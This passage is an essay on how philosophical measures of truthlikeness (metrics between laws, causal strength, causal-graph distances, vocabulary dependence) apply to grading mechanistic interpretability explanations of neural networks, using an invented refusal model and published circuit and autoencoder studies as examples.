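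Beckers and colleagues define distances for causal models that avoid some of these problems, since they measure how far a specific algorithm's responses are from the network's. In the likeness approach's terms, these are distances for single rows. But a partial explanation is usually compatible with many algorithms, some much closer to the network than others. Grading the explanation requires a rule for combining the algorithms' distances, so the extension problem arises for neural networks too.

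## Can an explanation predict the outputs well and still be wrong about the mechanism?

An explanation can predict a network's outputs well and be wrong about the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A network that adds 7 and 5 might count up from 7 or use a memorised table, and both methods give 12. Any score that compares only outputs cannot detect this mistake. Philosophers faced the same problem when they extended truthlikeness from lists of claims to scientific laws.

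### Distances between laws

Many scientific laws are functions, which give the value of one quantity for each value of another. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Approaching probabilistic laws*, measures the distance between a proposed law f and the true law g with the Minkowski metric:

Δₚ(f, g) = ( ∫ |f(x) − g(x)|ᵖ dx )^(1/p).

With p = 1, the metric adds up the absolute errors. With p = 2, large errors get more weight, and as p approaches infinity only the largest error counts. Niiniluoto defines closeness as 1/(1 + Δ), which is 1 for the true law and falls towards 0 as the errors grow.

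Other laws give probabilities, such as the chance that a radioactive atom decays within an hour. For these, Niiniluoto recommends KL divergence with the true distribution as the first argument, building on a 1980 proposal by Roger Rosenkrantz. Researchers who score a circuit by its KL divergence from the full model use the same measure, with the full model's output distribution as the first argument. In effect, they measure the truthlikeness of a probabilistic law about the model's outputs.

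KL divergence breaks down when an explanation rules out something that happens. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests. One explanation predicts that it always refuses, and another that it refuses half the time. The second has a divergence of 0.49. The first gives a probability of zero to answers that the model does produce, so its divergence is infinite. For such cases Niiniluoto recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

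JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

With base-2 logarithms, Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. "Always refuses" now scores 0.025 and "refuses half the time" scores 0.21, which reverses their order under KL divergence. A circuit inside a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so infinite KL values mainly affect explanations that people state as exact rules.

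Neither divergence depends on how similar the possible outputs are. Suppose a model refuses, answers partially or answers fully, each with probability 1/3. One circuit gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and another gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Both have a KL divergence of 0.23, although the second circuit answers fully twice as often as the model. Niiniluoto suggests measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If refusing and answering fully are 1 apart, with a partial answer halfway between them, the distances are 1/6 for the first circuit and 1/4 for the second.

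Some philosophers argue that a theory's predictive success would be inexplicable unless the theory were close to the truth (the "no miracle" argument). Fatollahi (2023), in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, defends a version in which closeness to the truth means low KL divergence. This definition makes the argument easier to accept but weakens its conclusion, because a theory can predict probabilities close to the true ones and still be wrong about what produces them.

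### Accuracy and shape

Niiniluoto acknowledges that the Minkowski metric compares the values of two laws, not their mathematical forms. García-Lapeña argues in *Truthlikeness for deterministic and probabilistic laws* (2021) that this makes the metric inadequate even for grading laws, because a law with accurate values can misdescribe how a system behaves.

For example, suppose the true law is f(x) = x for values of x from 0 to 10. Here are two false laws, with errors averaged over that range and the typical slope error calculated as a root mean square:

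| Proposed law | Mean error | Largest error | Typical error in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x + 0.5 sin(10x) | 0.32 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The wavy law is closer to the truth for every choice of p. But its slope varies between −4 and 6, while the true slope is always 1, so its slope is wrong by up to 5. It also predicts a decrease over about 44% of the range, although the true quantity increases throughout. If x is the strength of the danger signal and f(x) is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, an engineer who believed the wavy law would often expect a slightly stronger signal to make refusal less likely. The law x + 1 overstates that tendency everywhere, but it gives exactly the right effect for any change in the signal.

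García-Lapeña therefore grades laws on two factors, accuracy and "nomicity". Nomicity covers behaviour that a comparison of values misses, and García-Lapeña measures it by the Euclidean distance between the laws' derivatives. Both factors are necessary, since x + 1,000 has the right slope everywhere but the wrong values.

Combining the two factors requires choosing weights. In a simple weighted sum of the mean error and the typical slope error, x + 1 scores better than the wavy law unless accuracy gets more than about 84% of the weight. But this threshold depends on the units. If x is measured in units a tenth as large, every slope becomes a tenth as large, and the wavy law scores better once accuracy gets just over a third of the weight. A usable formula has to put the two factors on a common scale before weighting them.

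García-Lapeña extends the approach to probabilistic laws and measures their accuracy with KL divergence. Two such laws can be equally accurate even if one implies more truths about how the system behaves.

Researchers could do something similar for neural networks by comparing a circuit's gradients with the full model's. They would take the gradients with respect to activations, which vary continuously, because text is discrete. This would help them find explanations that correctly predict the effects of small changes, but it wouldn't identify the mechanism. For example, "double x" and "add x to itself" are different procedures with the same values and slopes everywhere.

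### What the model would do on other inputs

Philosophers also distinguish the actual truth, about what exists or has happened, from the nomic truth, about what is possible and impossible under the laws of nature. In *Models, postulates, and generalized nomic truth approximation*, Kuipers (2016) treats the nomic truth as what scientists try to approach.

An explanation of a network should match what the network would do on every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. A claim such as "head 1 detects dangerous requests" is general, and people want explanations partly to predict what a model will do on new requests. An explanation that is correct only on the test prompts may do little more than summarize the test results.

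In the invented refusal model, suppose the second path, which carries answers past the danger signal, is active on one prompt in 10,000. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. On such a set, "A, B and not C" can predict every output correctly even though it wrongly rules out the second path. Users looking for a jailbreak don't choose their prompts at random, so they may find the path much sooner than random testing would.

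The choice of target also determines how to rank the two explanations of the model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests. Niiniluoto discusses a similar case. If about 95% of swans are white, "all swans are white" is closer to the true proportion than "half of swans are white". But it wrongly rules out black swans, which counts against it if the aim is also to know which kinds exist. Similarly, "always refuses" is closer to how often the model refuses, but the other explanation is more useful to an engineer who needs to know whether a dangerous answer is possible.

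### The strengths of causes

Every measure in this section so far has graded predictions about outputs. Northcott (2013), in *Verisimilitude*, instead proposes that a scientific model is approximately true if it accurately captures the strengths of the causes present in a given situation.

One motivation is that logically similar mistakes can differ greatly in importance. Northcott (2004), in *Approximate truth and causal strength in science*, argues that the only solution is to weight claims by something other than logic, and suggests causal strength. Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, defines the strength of a cause C as

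E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where E is the amount of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is a baseline level for comparison, and W is the background conditions. The strength of a kick, for example, is the ball's acceleration with the kick minus its acceleration without it, other things being equal.

An ablation experiment measures the same kind of difference. C₁ is a component's normal activity, C₀ is the replacement value, and W is the prompt and the rest of the network. Let E be the refusal model's logit for refusing minus its logit for answering. On an ordinary dangerous request, suppose E is 4.0 normally and 4.3 with the second path switched off, so the path's strength is −0.3. On a jailbreak, suppose E is −1.0 normally and 3.5 with the path off, so the strength is −4.5. An explanation that includes the false claim that this path doesn't exist implies a strength of zero in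 both cases. It is therefore off by 0.3 on the ordinary request and by 4.5 on the jailbreak, but a likeness measure counts one false claim both times.

A cause's strength depends on the baseline it is compared with and on the background conditions. Northcott compares this with substitutions in sport, where a new player's impact depends partly on who went off. Once the cause, effect, baseline and background are specified, however, the strength is as objective as a relative velocity. This makes Miller and colleagues' results on ablation less troubling. Two ablations that give a component different strengths may both be right, because they compare its activity with different alternatives.

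The strengths of individual causes also don't have to sum to their combined effect. If removing either head 1 or head 2 on its own lowers the refusal score from 4.0 to 0.5, each has a strength of 3.5. Their strengths total 7.0, but removing both lowers the score by only 3.5. Northcott accepts that several causes can each be responsible for most of an effect.

An experimenter could grade a circuit this way by measuring each component's strength inside the circuit and again inside the full model. Wang and colleagues' completeness test already removes the same parts from both. The main difficulty is keeping the background constant. Northcott notes that changing a cause generally changes the background too, but sets this aside as a technicality. The change matters in GPT-2 small, because ablating the name movers alters the activity of the backup heads. This makes the name movers look like weak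 causes, even though they normally contribute a lot to the output. Holding the backup heads at their normal activity during the ablation would give a better estimate of the name movers' normal contribution.

Northcott also argues that judgments of closeness apply only to models of particular situations, not to general theories. An explanation of refusal would then get one grade for ordinary requests and another for jailbreaks, with no overall grade for the network. Separate grades are less convenient than a single number, but they would prevent good results on common prompts from hiding a failure on rare ones.

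### Distances between causal models

Another approach is to compare the causal diagrams that two explanations imply. The structural Hamming distance counts the arrows on which two diagrams differ, but it can give equal scores to mistakes with very different consequences. Suppose the true diagram of the refusal model has a chain from head 1 to the danger signal, to head 2, to refusal, and a separate arrow from the second path to refusal. One explanation omits the arrow from the signal to head 2, and another omits the arrow from the second path to refusal. Both differ from the true diagram by one arrow. But the first explanation makes four mistakes about what affects what, because it implies that neither head 1 nor the signal affects head 2 or refusal. The second makes only one mistake, which is to imply that the second path doesn't affect refusal.

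There are several reasonable ways to compare causal diagrams, so *The Similarity of Causal Structure* (Eva, Stern and Hartmann, 2018) defines several similarity metrics and several ways to decide which should take priority. *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs* (Wahl and Runge, 2025) adds distances based on which variables a diagram separates from one another, because counting arrows doesn't capture those differences.

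Measures like these are very sensitive to the level of description. A circuit that keeps 1% of a network's connections lacks the other 99%, however well it reproduces the behaviour. The comparison is fairer if the target is also a simplified diagram of the network, described in the same terms, but researchers then have to know that diagram.

A causal diagram can have every arrow right and still be seriously wrong about the mechanism, because arrows don't show what each cause does. *A Ladder of Causal Distances* (Peyrard and West, 2021) gives an example with two variables, A and B. In one model B equals A plus random noise, and in the other B equals −A plus noise. Both models have a single arrow from A to B, so the structural Hamming distance between them is zero. If A is a daily dose of a drug and B is the gain in life expectancy, the drug lengthens life on average in one model and shortens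 it in the other. If the dose varies little compared with the noise, observational data from the two models will also look similar. But if an experimenter sets A to 10, the models predict average values of 10 and −10 for B.

Peyrard and West define three distances to cover such cases:

- The observational distance compares the probabilities that two models give when nobody intervenes.
- The interventional distance averages the differences that appear when an experimenter sets each variable to various values. By convention, it also includes the case with no intervention.
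- The counterfactual distance starts from something that was actually observed and compares what the models imply would have happened under an intervention.

Two models at zero counterfactual distance are also at zero interventional distance, and zero interventional distance implies zero observational distance, but neither implication holds in reverse.

A simplified refusal model can show how the first two would grade "A, B and not C". The danger signal is on for half of all requests, and the second path is active on a random 1% of requests. The model refuses if the signal is on and the path is inactive, but the explanation predicts a refusal whenever the signal is on.

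| Intervention | Model refuses | Explanation predicts | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Signal on | 99% | 100% | 1 |
| Signal off | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Second path on | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| Second path off | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If we compare only refusal rates, the observational distance is 0.5 points. The interventional distance, averaged with equal weight over no intervention, setting the signal and setting the path, is (0.5 + 0.5 + 25)/3, or about 8.7 points. It is larger because switching the path on exposes a mistake that ordinary prompts rarely reveal. Equal weighting is a choice, and Peyrard and West allow users to give more weight to the interventions they care about.

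An explanation that leaves out the second path gives an experimenter no variable to set for that path, so its interventional distance, measured on the variables it shares with the model, is only 0.5 points. Circuit faithfulness treats leaving out a path the same as denying that it has any effect, but interventional distance hardly penalises the omission. Anyone who uses interventional distance also needs a separate check on how much of the network the explanation covers.

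The counterfactual distance can detect errors that cancel across prompts. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of prompts, and ablating a head makes it refuse only the other half. The refusal rate stays at 50%, as it would if the head did nothing, even though the ablation changed the outcome for every prompt. The counterfactual level is unusually easy to test in a network because researchers can rerun the same prompt while intervening on one component.

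The choice of distance can change which methods seem best. Peyrard and West compared 90 random pairs of causal models and found little correlation between their interventional distance and a popular measure based on diagrams. They also ranked algorithms that infer causal models from data using several distances, and the rankings differed.

### Six algorithms with the same answers

All these distances require someone to state the mechanism before grading it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They started with a task for which they knew the answer.

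Sun and Toneva devised six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check the result in different ways. One of these checks whether every step between neighbours is equal, and another checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeated numbers without sorting, which works because a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 must contain a repeat if any number is missing.

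They wrote each algorithm as a program and compiled it into a transformer. They then trained 100 variants of each transformer to respond to internal interventions as the original does. The variants had 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 attention heads per layer, and their activations differed widely in size. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Any two of these networks must therefore agree on at least 92% of the test lists. If someone used a counting network to explain a sorting network, the explanation would predict the sorting network's answers well but be wrong about how that network reaches them.

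To compare the networks' internal activity, Sun and Toneva measured how well a linear formula could convert the activations of one network into those of another, and vice versa. They then checked whether a network was closer to a variant with the same algorithm or to a network from the other group. If both groups use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. Their score, called congruity, is

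1 − |2r − 1|,

where r is the proportion of comparisons in which the variant with the same algorithm is closer. A score of 1 means that the activations don't distinguish the groups. If the variant is closer 80% of the time, the score is 0.4, and if it is always closer, the score is 0.

Networks that used the same algorithm had high congruity. Among the four sorting algorithms, average congruity was 0.43, meaning the variant was closer about 79% of the time. Between the sorting and counting families, the average was 0.01, so the variant was closer in nearly every comparison. The scores therefore distinguished the two families almost perfectly. They also suggest that two ways of checking a sorted list are more alike than sorting and counting are.

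This is strong evidence that internal activity can reveal differences that don't appear in the outputs. But the conditions were favourable, because the training method made variants of the same algorithm respond similarly to interventions. Ordinarily trained networks may represent an algorithm's steps less consistently.

Sun and Toneva also tested pretrained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the indirect-object task. Earlier researchers had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 solve it with the same circuit, while models in the Pythia family use a different one that is consistent across sizes. To produce variants, Sun and Toneva replaced the activity of attention heads outside the known circuit with activity from a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, compared with 0.13 between them.

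If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. For example, congruity was high between Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and the earlier research had also found that they work the same way. But the Pythia and GPT-2 families also differ in training data and architecture, which could explain some of the gap between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

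A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it names a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general, about the same for articles and prepositions, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. Comparisons are safest within one experiment, because the score depends on the task and on how the experimenter produces the variants. For example, 0.48 is slightly above the average for the four sorting algorithms, but this does not show that predicting text and naming parts of speech are more alike than two ways of checking a sorted list.

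Sun and Toneva's theory also has a rule for the extension problem. An algorithm is compatible with many networks, as a partial explanation is compatible with many rows in the refusal model. They define the distance between two algorithms as the largest distance from any network that carries out one of them to the nearest network that carries out the other. They then prove that

distance between algorithms ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between representations + other errors,

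where κ₁ and κ₂ are the greatest distances between two networks that carry out the same algorithm. For a vague algorithm, κ is large, and similar activations then reveal little about whether the algorithms match. In the extreme case, a description that specifies only the outputs is compatible with every network that produces them.

The choice of interventions also determines how much detail the method uses to compare algorithms. An experimenter who alters only unimportant heads treats everything else as part of the algorithm. The method may also miss a match between networks that represent the same information in more complicated ways, because it compares activations with linear formulas.

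High congruity means that two networks probably work alike, but it doesn't show how either works. To grade an explanation this way, researchers would have to build networks that follow it and compare them with the model, as Sun and Toneva did with their six programs. For a model that refuses dangerous requests, this would mean writing a program that recognises danger, which is much harder than writing one that sorts ten numbers.

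## Does the score change with the vocabulary in which the explanation is written?

The score changes with the vocabulary for most measures that distinguish small mistakes from large ones. These measures count mistakes claim by claim, so their results depend on which claims are atomic in the chosen vocabulary. David Miller, one of the two philosophers who refuted Popper's definition in 1974, also argued that a change of vocabulary can reverse the ranking of two false descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most powerful and influential argument against the likeness approach.

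### One error or three

In the refusal model, claim A is that head 1 detects a dangerous request, B is that head 2 turns the danger signal into a refusal, and C is that a second path can carry an answer past the signal. Now define two more claims:

- **M:** A is true if and only if B is true.
- **N:** A is true if and only if C is true.

Someone could describe the model with A, M and N as the atomic claims instead of A, B and C. Since A, B and C are all true, M and N are also true, and the target becomes "A, M and N".

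| First vocabulary | Errors | Second vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | A, M, N | 0 |
| A, B, not C | 1 | A, M, not N | 1 |
| not A, B, C | 1 | not A, not M, not N | 3 |
| not A, not B, C | 2 | not A, M, not N | 2 |
| not A, not B, not C | 3 | not A, M, N | 1 |

The description "not A, B and C" is wrong only about which part detects danger. But when A is false and B and C are true, M and N are both false, so the description has three errors in the second vocabulary. In the wholly wrong description, A, B and C are all false, which makes M and N true and leaves only one error in that vocabulary.

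The scores of partial explanations can change too. The true partial explanation "B and C" has an average distance from the target of 0.5 in the first vocabulary and 1.5 in the second, the same as for an empty explanation. Its score on Cevolani and Festa's measure falls from 2/3 to 0.

Logic alone doesn't favour either vocabulary. M and N are defined using "if and only if", but B and C can be defined the same way from A, M and N. B is true exactly when A and M are both true or both false, and C is true exactly when A and N are. So if that kind of definition makes M and N artificial, someone who started with A, M and N could call B and C artificial for the same reason.

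Popper's definition doesn't depend on the vocabulary, because translating an explanation doesn't change what follows from it. The measure that counts the rows on which an explanation and the target disagree doesn't depend on it either. But neither can distinguish an explanation with one mistake from an explanation with three.

The reversal extends beyond M and N. The eight rows allow 840 different vocabularies of three atomic claims, if a claim and its negation count as the same. For any two wrong rows, some of these vocabularies put the first closer to the target and others put the second closer. Averaged over all 840, every wrong row is 12/7 (about 1.71) errors from the target. Treating all vocabularies equally therefore leaves every complete false description tied, which was the problem with Popper's definition.

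### Lists of features

Interpretability researchers face this problem even without inventing odd claims, because a network doesn't come with a list of its atomic features. Many get one from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. They have to choose how many features it learns, and that choice affects which features they get.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents one shape at a time, which can be a circle, a square or a triangle, in red, green or blue. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. Training favours the nine because it penalises an autoencoder for having many features active at once, and a blue square activates two of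 the six features but only one of the nine.

The two lists carry the same information, but mistakes count differently on each. Suppose the network represents a blue square. One explanation claims it represents a blue triangle, and another claims it represents a red circle. On the list of six, the first explanation is wrong about two features and the second about four. On the list of nine, each is wrong about two, so the first explanation gets no credit for the right colour.

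Leask and colleagues also compared real autoencoders, mainly ones trained on a layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one reproduced the activations better. Some features improved the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller autoencoder had missed something. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the one with 768. Other features mostly duplicated information that the smaller autoencoder already covered.

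Some features in larger lists combine simpler ones, however, so a larger list isn't simply more complete. The researchers trained a second autoencoder to break down the 49,152 features of a large autoencoder into combinations of 2,304 simpler features. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for science, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. Many of the simpler features resembled those that small autoencoders learn directly.

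This is good evidence that autoencoder size determines what counts as a basic feature. It doesn't show that the simpler features are the real basic units, because they account for only about 55% of the variation in the larger ones. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether a unique, complete list of indivisible features exists.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Circuits and their interpretations aren't unique either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

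They first listed every possible circuit, ran each one alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activity. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

They also started from the opposite direction, with two algorithms for XOR, and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that every swap of activations gave the predicted output. Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so the score doesn't show which one the network uses.

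Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in models that perform many tasks. But a bigger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

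These counts may exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places, even if the difference is slight. A researcher has reason to doubt a claim if even two explanations disagree about it, but not if thousands of explanations all include it. Knowing how far apart the explanations are would be more useful, but measuring that distance requires a vocabulary for describing them.

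Pretrained language models can have interchangeable parts too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate name, Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question.

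| Model | Questions on which the full group changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions on which two subsets with no shared neuron each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets like these existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. If this pattern holds, explanations of a model's confident answers may be closer to unique. The pattern needs a new test, because Yavuz chose the line between less and more confident after seeing some of the results. Yavuz also identified the subsets by the model's preference between two answers, without checking what the model would write.

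### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

Researchers can also choose the alignment map, which connects an algorithm's variables to a network's activity. They often use a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into a new set of variables, and assign some of these to each step of the algorithm. To intervene on a step, they replace its variables with values from another input and convert everything back into activations. The usual linear maps can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, while non-linear maps can also bend it.

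Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
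4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second and third assumptions suggest why the result holds. If a layer still contains the whole input, a flexible enough map can calculate from it whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, the map can then convert the variables into activity that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation, a perfect score does not show that the network uses the algorithm.

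Sutter and colleagues found something similar when they trained maps on real networks. They tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted Pythia language models almost perfectly, even when the models still had random weights and couldn't do the task.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. In another experiment, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps weren't flexible enough.

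### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, so they at least distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But networks may represent some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it.

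*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features into a combination that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More restrictive maps reduced the risk of such spurious pathways but failed on tasks that required more flexibility.

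*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact fit, in which a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, may not determine where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, a researcher has to impose a further condition, such as assigning each variable to a separate block of the network.

Restricting the map is still worthwhile. A researcher can report scores for maps of increasing flexibility, test the maps on new inputs, and repeat the test on a network with random weights. If an algorithm scores 95% on both the trained network and the random one, the score is not evidence of what training produced. These checks can expose a map that is too flexible, but several algorithms may still pass them.

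### Privileged features

Some philosophers reply to Miller that certain properties are more fundamental than others. On this view, "hot" and "rainy" pick out real divisions in nature, while "hot if and only if rainy" does not. David Armstrong left it to developed science to discover which properties are fundamental. The Encyclopedia suggests that one sign of a fundamental property may be that it takes part in real causal relations.

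This reply works well for the refusal model because its three claims concern separate parts. If a model fit the description "not A, B and C", an engineer could turn it into the actual model by moving the detection of danger to head 1 and changing nothing else. That is one repair, even though it changes whether A, M and N are true. Turning the wholly wrong model into the actual one takes three repairs, although only one error is counted in the second vocabulary. If closeness means the number of separate repairs, A, B and C are the right atomic claims.

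Real networks often don't have such clearly separate parts. Suppose x and y are the activities of two neurons. An experimenter can change x while holding y constant, but can just as easily change x + y while holding x − y constant. The ability to intervene is therefore no reason to prefer x and y over x + y and x − y. If later layers respond only to the sum, that is a good reason to use the sum and difference, but later layers may use both neurons in many different combinations.

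A causal effect also doesn't show what a component represents. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities, while random neurons had almost no effect. The same neurons also affected reworded and new questions. But replacing their activity with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The neurons supported the answer but showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city. Northcott's measure of causal strength can't determine which vocabulary to use either, since someone has to specify a cause before measuring its strength.

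The Encyclopedia adds that closeness is hard to estimate if nobody knows which vocabulary is fundamental. Suppose a researcher learns only that B is true. In the first vocabulary, "not A, B and C" must then be closer to the target than "not A, not B and C", since they differ only on B. In the second vocabulary, the former has three errors and the latter has two, so the latter is closer. The researcher could assign a probability to each vocabulary and average the distances, but would need evidence for those probabilities. Interventions can provide some, so this evidence is easier to get for networks than for most subjects.

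### Are the two vocabularies equivalent?

Tichý rejected the assumption that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the first vocabulary, the target and "not A, B and C" are neighbours because they differ in only one atomic claim. In the second, their supposed translations differ in three. If a possibility's neighbours are part of its identity, at least one of the translations is wrong. The two rankings then cover different possibilities, so they don't conflict.

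The Encyclopedia connects this reply with Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that genuine properties occupy convex regions, so that anything between two instances of a property is also an instance. The rows where B is true form a convex region when A, B and C are the atomic claims, but not when A, M and N are. However, the rows where M is true form a convex region only in the second vocabulary, so the proposal favours whichever atomic claims we start with and gives no reason to prefer the first vocabulary.

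Tichý's reply also has implausible consequences. Physicists can state classical mechanics in terms of mass and position or of mass and momentum, and they normally regard the two versions as equivalent. On Tichý's view, the versions may not be equivalent. Two teams with the same evidence could also reach corresponding conclusions, yet one could be close to the truth in its own terms and the other far from it. There would be no common standard for comparing them. This is especially implausible for a neural network, where both teams study the same weights and predict the same result for every experiment.

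### Choosing a vocabulary for a purpose

Researchers can also accept that scores depend on the vocabulary and choose a vocabulary that suits their purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes to find which works best for the task. For example, suppressing everything blue requires a feature for blue, but the list of nine would work better for suppressing only blue squares.

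This makes many disagreements manageable, but several vocabularies may serve a purpose equally well and still rank explanations differently. Researchers could also wait until they see the results, then choose the vocabulary that makes their explanation look best. They can reduce this risk by stating the purpose and vocabulary before scoring, then rescoring the explanation in other reasonable vocabularies. For example, "A, B and not C" has one error whether the atomic claims are A, B and C or A, M and N, so its score is more stable than that of "not A, B and C".

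The vocabulary is one of several choices that can affect the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in circuit analysis and traced their effects on a statement for a regulator. It concludes that circuit-level evidence isn't robust to reasonable variation in the analysis.

### Is there one correct decomposition?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network which performs well on new data already contains a single correct explanation of its own behaviour for researchers to discover. This "ur-explanation", as they call it, consists of the computations the network performs on the representations it has learned. They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the network's.

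They support this view by applying the "no miracle" argument twice. First, a network's success on new data would be an extraordinary coincidence if its representations didn't correspond to anything real. Second, if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave as representations when an experimenter changes them, it would be another such coincidence if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

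Méloux and colleagues' results weaken the second step, because thousands of incompatible explanations of one network met strict standards of success. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their standard is stricter, since a circuit that omits active neurons, for instance, doesn't reproduce a whole layer. But to derive activations from a simple algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which brings back the problem of overly flexible maps. The "no miracle" argument also shows at most that a successful explanation is approximately right, and it gives little reason to think that only one explanation can be approximately right.

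In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for "one true decomposition". They point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the correct one. A neuron's firing can be a basic step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself in terms of channels in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene, not by whether it matches a network's "real" structure.

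The two positions are closer than they appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that which explanation is best for a person depends on that person's concepts and aims, including how much precision they need and how they measure it. There could be one underlying explanation and many useful simplifications of it.

Pluralism about levels also doesn't reconcile all the competing explanations. An explanation of a neuron's firing and an explanation of its membrane channels can both be true because they are at different levels. But if one explanation of the XOR network treats a neuron as an AND gate and another treats it as an OR gate, they conflict at the same level. Williams and colleagues' standard might favour the more useful one, but if both predict every intervention equally well, usefulness won't distinguish them.

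*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this kind of underdetermination as inherent in reasoning from finite evidence rather than a failure of method. It also discusses constructive empiricism, the view that scientists can accept a theory for its correct predictions without believing its claims about unobservable things. On this view, researchers can use an autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that these are the network's real concepts. That is a sensible way to use a feature list of uncertain status, but it measures only how well the list predicts, not how close it comes to the mechanism.

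*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found signs that circuits are still not unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but, as its title indicates, different circuits can carry out the same mechanism. If so, a vocabulary of individual connections is too fine for some purposes, and a coarser one that treats these circuits as equivalent would give a more stable target. It is unknown whether circuits made of features rather than components also vary in this way. Sun and Toneva's comparison of networks could help test which circuits are equivalent without an alignment map, although its linear formulas still rely on an assumption about how networks represent information.

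## How can closeness be estimated when the true mechanism is not known?

Likeness measures compare an explanation with the truth, but nobody has a complete, readable account of how a large model works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma, because researchers who can find out the truth don't need a measure of closeness to it, and those who can't have no way to apply one.

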